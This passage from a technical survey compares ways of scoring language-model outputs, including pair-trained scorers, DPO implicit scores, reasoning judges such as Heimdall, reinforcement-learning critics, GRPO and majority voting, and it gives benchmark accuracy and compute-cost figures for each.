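for any two prefixes x and x′. The ideal score is thus the log odds of success plus an unknown constant for each problem. In the worked example, the odds are 0.053 after step A and 1.5 after step B, which is 28.5 times as high, so the best difference is log 28.5, or 3.35. But values of 0.33 and 0.93 would give the same difference, so nobody can read the true values of 0.05 and 0.60 off the scores.

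Montgomery and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared scores, which keeps them centred around zero. This fixes the scores' additive constant by convention, regardless of how often the generator succeeds.

The unknown constant doesn't affect best-of-N or the choice among continuations of one prefix, but it makes pair-trained scorers less suitable for deciding when to accept an attempt or give up on a problem. Engineers can fit a sigmoid to scores on held-out attempts, but this corrects only for the average constant, and a new problem's constant may differ.

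The network cannot lower its loss just by recognising easy problems, because both attempts in a pair are at the same problem. However, problems whose attempts are all right or all wrong supply no pairs. Montgomery's team collected ten responses to each of 32,000 problems, discarded the problems that supplied no pairs, and trained on 11,420 groups. Each of the ten responses came from a different language model, so the scorer could also have learned to favour the style of the stronger models.

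Wang and colleagues trained a pair-based scorer with the same data and number of parameters as their value model. The table gives accuracy in percent for 256 attempts by their 1.5-billion-parameter generator.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 71.0 | 38.9 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 39.7 |
| Weighted vote, pair-trained scorer | 72.0 | 40.5 | 25.3 | 24.6 | 40.6 |
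| Weighted vote, value model | 69.6 | 45.1 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Steering and weighted vote, pair-trained scorer | 73.1 | 40.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 42.3 |
| Steering and weighted vote, value model | 72.0 | 46.7 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 45.7 |

When the scorers steered generation, the value model led the pair-trained scorer by 3.4 points, or about four of the 120 problems, though the pair-trained scorer was slightly ahead on AIME 2024. The value model also led by 2.6 points when both only weighted the votes of finished attempts, so most of the gap doesn't depend on judging unfinished text. One likely cause is that a weighted vote adds up scores, which makes their scale matter as well as their order.

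### Scores read from a preference-trained language model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs without giving it a separate scoring head. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, used it to make a verifier. Let G be a language model fine-tuned on worked solutions and D a copy that training will change. The score of attempt y at problem x is implicit in the probabilities that the two models give to the text:

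r(x, y) = β log [D(y|x) / G(y|x)]

where β is a constant. Putting this score into the pair loss makes D raise the probability of successes, relative to G, and lower that of failures.

The team collected data in three rounds of 16 attempts per problem. After each round they retrained the generator on the correct solutions and kept both correct and wrong ones to train the verifier. With Llama 2 and Code Llama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the whole system beat earlier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in code, partly because the generator was better. In a direct comparison using LoRA for both verifiers, the one trained with DPO ranked finished attempts better than the outcome-trained design of Cobbe and colleagues.

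In a later study, however, Wang's team (2025) found that outcome labels worked better than pairs on much longer reasoning, although their pair-trained scorer had an explicit scoring head and did not use DPO. The best choice may depend on the task and on how much of the network engineers can train.

Hosseini and colleagues ranked attempts by D's probability alone instead of the ratio, which tends to favour short attempts. If every token had a probability of 0.9, a 100-token attempt would be about 190 times as probable as a 150-token one. The ratio avoids much of this bias, because G's probability shrinks with length too, but computing it requires running both models.

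The logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens, so engineers can also read it partway through an attempt. Suppose G is the generator and training made D exactly G's distribution conditioned on success. The ratio at a prefix s would then be V(s)/p. In the worked example, it would be 0.05/0.16, or 0.31, after step A and 0.60/0.16, or 3.75, after step B. These ratios rank the steps correctly, but converting them to probabilities requires knowing p separately. DPO training is also not guaranteed to produce such a D.

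*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) applied implicit scores to agents. It estimates the value of individual actions with Monte Carlo tree search, uses the estimates to pair better actions with worse ones, and trains a language model on the pairs with DPO. At each step, the agent takes the action this model scores highest. This doubled the performance of a small agent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and improved it by 75% on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The scorer also helped agents built on other language models, but by less, probably because their actions differed from those in the training data. Like a value model, an implicit scorer can therefore be less useful for generators other than the one that produced its training data.

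### Judges that reason before a verdict

A reasoning judge is a language model that reads an attempt, writes out an analysis and ends with a verdict. Heimdall, AgentV-RL and SWE-Critix all use reinforcement learning with the same reward, +1 if the verdict matches the outcome label and −1 if it doesn't. At this stage the judge learns only from outcome labels, as a value model does, but it can generate thousands of tokens checking the work before giving its verdict.

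Two methods are commonly used to turn a judge's verdicts into a graded score. Yang and colleagues had their judge write 16 separate critiques of each solution and used the share that ended in "True". Zhang and colleagues' AgentV-RL uses the probability that the judge gives to the word "True" after its analysis. Neither score necessarily equals the chance of success, because rewarding the judge for correct verdicts pushes such scores towards 0 or 1.

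#### What the extra tokens buy

Judges can be very accurate. When Shi and Jin took a majority over 64 verdicts, Heimdall's accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 94.5% to 97.5%. Its accuracy was about 96% on AIME 2025, which they had not used to choose the model. OpenAI's o1-mini, without special training, scored 80.9% on the 2024 problems and 75.3% on the 2025 problems. Heimdall was trained on one generator's solutions, but it was right about 90% of the time on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also judged nine of ten olympiad proofs correctly, although its training included no proofs.

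AgentV-RL's judge checks each solution twice, once forwards from the premises and once backwards from the answer. Its best-of-128 accuracy on MATH was 79.0%, compared with 72.4% for an untrained 4-billion-parameter judge and 55.4% for a 70-billion-parameter scorer that outputs only a number. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model did better than the judge, with 95.4% against 93.3%. All the other scorers were off-the-shelf models, so we can infer little from this comparison about a value model trained on the generator's own rollouts.

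One verification by this judge takes 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds on average, measured while one processor handled 128 verifications at once. Judging 128 attempts at one problem therefore takes more than a million tokens. Unlike a bare number, however, the judge's critiques can guide revision. After one round of revision, the solver's accuracy on MATH reached 84.2% with these critiques, compared with 80.0% with critiques from the untrained judge.

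Yang's judge improved accuracy only slightly for the amount of computation it used. It wrote 16 critiques of each of 16 solutions, or 256 critiques per problem. Overall accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.7% with a plain vote to 58.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, and from 61.8% to 63.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. A process reward model that generated no text reached 57.3% and 62.3% on the same benchmarks.

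In coding, Hu and Chong first had GPT-5.5 compare a successful and a failed session on the same issue and explain what made the difference. They trained SWE-Critix on 10,390 such explanations, then on test results alone. The final judge's overall accuracy of 78% hides large differences between the sources of the tasks:

| Source of tasks | Always predicting success | SWE-Critix |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 68% | 62% |
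| SWE-rebench | 65% | 78% |
| SWE-smith | 66% | 82% |

The reinforcement learning took 533 hours on 128 processors, or about 68,000 processor-hours. Training Wang's value model took about 3,000 processor-hours, with different hardware and shorter text. Hu and Chong have not yet tested how well SWE-Critix selects among attempts or how it compares with other trained verifiers.

#### Judges at equal compute

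Comparing a judge with a majority vote over the same number of attempts ignores the cost of judging. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the total cost of S attempts with V verdicts each as

S(1 + cV)

where c is the length of a written verdict relative to an attempt, and the same size of model writes both. In their main experiment c was 2. With 32 verdicts per attempt, each judged attempt then costs as much as 65 unjudged ones, so four judged attempts cost as much as a vote over 260.

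Their judge, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, easily beat the vote on MATH when both used the same number of attempts, but when both used the same amount of computation, the vote did better until the budget was large. The judge needed eight times as much computation to match the vote and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. It helped most on hard problems. The vote stopped improving at around 128 attempts, so a user with computation left beyond that point gains more from judging than from further sampling.

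Montgomery and colleagues compared Heimdall with a 1.5-billion-parameter network that outputs one number. Both systems scored attempts by a 32-billion-parameter generator and combined the scores with a vote. Scoring 32 attempts with the small network took 2% of the computation needed to generate them, while judging each attempt once with Heimdall took more than 150%.

At a budget of 13.8 minutes per AIME 2025 problem, the small network's system was 15.3 points more accurate than Heimdall's. That figure overstates its advantage, because by the team's timings the budget allowed about 16 attempts with the small network but only one or two with Heimdall checking each attempt twice. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall could check four attempts, the lead was 2.8 points. The small network stayed ahead for budgets under 22.5 minutes. It was trained on pairs, so the experiment doesn't test an outcome value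 model directly, but computing a score would take the same amount of time.

Judges are most useful when accuracy matters far more than compute. Heimdall reached 83.3% on AIME 2025 with 256 attempts per problem and 64 verdicts on each attempt, or 16,384 verdicts per problem. Majority voting levelled off at 70%. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have given 93.3%. On four problems, only one of the 256 attempts was correct, and Heimdall picked it on one of those four.

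Many judges also need a finished attempt. Heimdall reads only the solution's final write-up, not the reasoning behind it, and SWE-Critix was trained only on sessions that ended in a submitted patch. Engineers could show a judge half an attempt, but checking the work so far is a different task from predicting whether this generator will succeed. Using a judge to steer generation would also take a lot of compute. At AgentV-RL's 8,349 tokens per judgment, scoring 256 candidates at each of four points would take about 8.5 million tokens per problem.

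### Critics trained alongside the generator

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a value network trained alongside the generator. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, uses the critic's predictions to estimate which tokens led to better or worse results than expected. The critic estimates the same quantity as an outcome value model, but for a generator that changes after every update.

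Critics often learn from bootstrapped targets, which mix the outcome label with the critic's own later predictions. If y is the label and v_t is the score after token t, a common target is

G_t = (1 − λ) v_{t+1} + λ G_{t+1}

where G at the last token equals y, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, every token gets the final label, as in an ordinary outcome value model. With λ = 0, this is the temporal-difference learning described earlier.

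Bootstrapping makes the targets less noisy. In the worked example, the final labels seen from the prompt have a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, while the true values after the first step have a standard deviation of 22. But the label has little influence on targets far from the end. With λ = 0.95, it makes up 0.6% of the target 100 tokens before the end, and the critic's own predictions make up the rest. In an attempt of 10,000 tokens, early scores would depend almost entirely on other scores and inherit their errors.

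Group-average methods do without the critic. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhang and colleagues and Hu and Chong both used to train their judges. It samples several attempts at one problem and gives every token of attempt i the same credit:

A_i = (y_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token of a success gets +1.73 and each token of a failure gets −0.58. The mean estimates p directly, without a second network that takes up memory and adds its own errors. This helps because ordinary critics can predict poorly on new problems, as the V0 experiments showed.

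The credit doesn't distinguish the tokens that mattered from those that didn't. A successful attempt that starts with step A gives A positive credit, even though A lowers the chance of success from 0.16 to 0.05. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the credit over many attempts that start with A averages 0.05 − 0.16, or −0.11, which is exactly A's advantage. But the generator needs many attempts to learn that A is a bad step, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in each attempt.

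Researchers have therefore looked for ways to divide the credit without bringing back a critic. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent periodically summarises its work and cites the most important turns. The method compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same problem, then gives those turns more weight. It outperformed strong alternatives on difficult search and research tasks. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also avoids a value network, and reassesses the agent's earlier steps using information the agent has after an attempt ends.

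The reasons for dropping the critic apply much less when the generator is frozen, because engineers train the value model once instead of at every update. Group averages also can't replace the value model when the system is in use, because they require labels for finished attempts. Engineers can still train a value model for a frozen generator on bootstrapped targets, and Hu and Chong list OpenHands' critic among the coding verifiers trained this way.

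### Scorers that need no training

Majority voting needs no labels and no second model, and it is the hardest untrained method to beat for the compute it uses. A trained scorer can still improve on it with little extra compute. In Montgomery's experiments, scoring 32 attempts added 2% to the compute, less than generating one more attempt would have, and votes that used the scores beat the plain vote by up to 5.1 points on AIME 2025. Scoring took so little compute because the scorer was far smaller than the generator and read only the final write-ups, not the reasoning. A scorer that is as large as the generator and reads everything, like the one Wang and colleagues used, roughly doubles the compute. The fair comparison for their 256 scored attempts is therefore a plain vote over about 512, though extra attempts usually improve a vote little at that size.

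The generator's own confidence is cheaper still, since the generator computes it while writing. A common version is the average log probability of the tokens:

(1/T) Σ log π(a_t | s_t)

The generator's confidence measures how expected the text was, not whether it will succeed. In the worked example, the generator gives step A a probability of 0.8 and step B a probability of 0.2, so ranking by confidence puts A first, although A is the worse step. In two experiments described earlier, trained scorers predicted success better than the generator's token probabilities did.

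Developers usually test scores for individual steps by training an agent with them and measuring how well it performs. This is expensive, and a bad result may come from the training setup rather than the scores. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that requires no training. For each action in a given situation, the test takes the Q-value of a strong reference policy, which is the expected result if the agent takes that action and the reference policy chooses all later ones. It then checks whether a method's scores rank the actions in the same order as the Q-values.

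The researchers compared 21 methods in four environments, using six open-weight language models. The methods included the agent's confidence and similarity between text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Prompting a language model to score the actions consistently beat recently published methods across model sizes and environments. A prompted model is therefore a sensible baseline for any new step scorer, including a value model.

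However, the ranking depends on the reference policy. In the earlier example, the stronger generator did better after step A and the original one did better after step B. If the stronger generator is the reference, a value model that correctly prefers B for the original generator would be scored as wrong. Engineers should test such a model with continuations from the generator that will finish the attempts.

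### The scorers compared

In the table, "reading" means running a network once over the text, which is much faster than writing the same number of tokens. The fourth column shows whether a well-trained scorer's output estimates the chance of success.

| Scorer | Labels needed | Works on unfinished text | Gives a probability | Cost per score | Tied to one generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | Pass/fail | Yes | Yes | One reading; almost nothing with a head on the generator's hidden states | Yes, especially on unfinished text |
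| Process reward model | One per step | Yes | Only if the labels estimate value | One reading | Only if the labels come from rollouts |
| Pair-trained scorer | A success and a failure at the same problem | Yes, but usually trained on whole attempts | No, only differences within a problem | One reading | Less so on finished attempts |
| Implicit score | Pairs of attempts or actions | Yes | No | One or two readings by full language models | Partly; smaller gains with other generators |
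| Reasoning judge | Pass/fail, sometimes with written explanations | Often not | Not reliably | Often thousands of written tokens | Weakly |
| Reinforcement-learning critic | Pass/fail, throughout training | Yes | Yes, if accurate | One reading, plus constant retraining | Yes, to its latest version |
| Majority vote | None | No | No, only the share of attempts that agree | Nothing beyond the attempts | Uses only that generator's answers |
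| Generator's confidence | None | Yes | No | Almost nothing | Yes |
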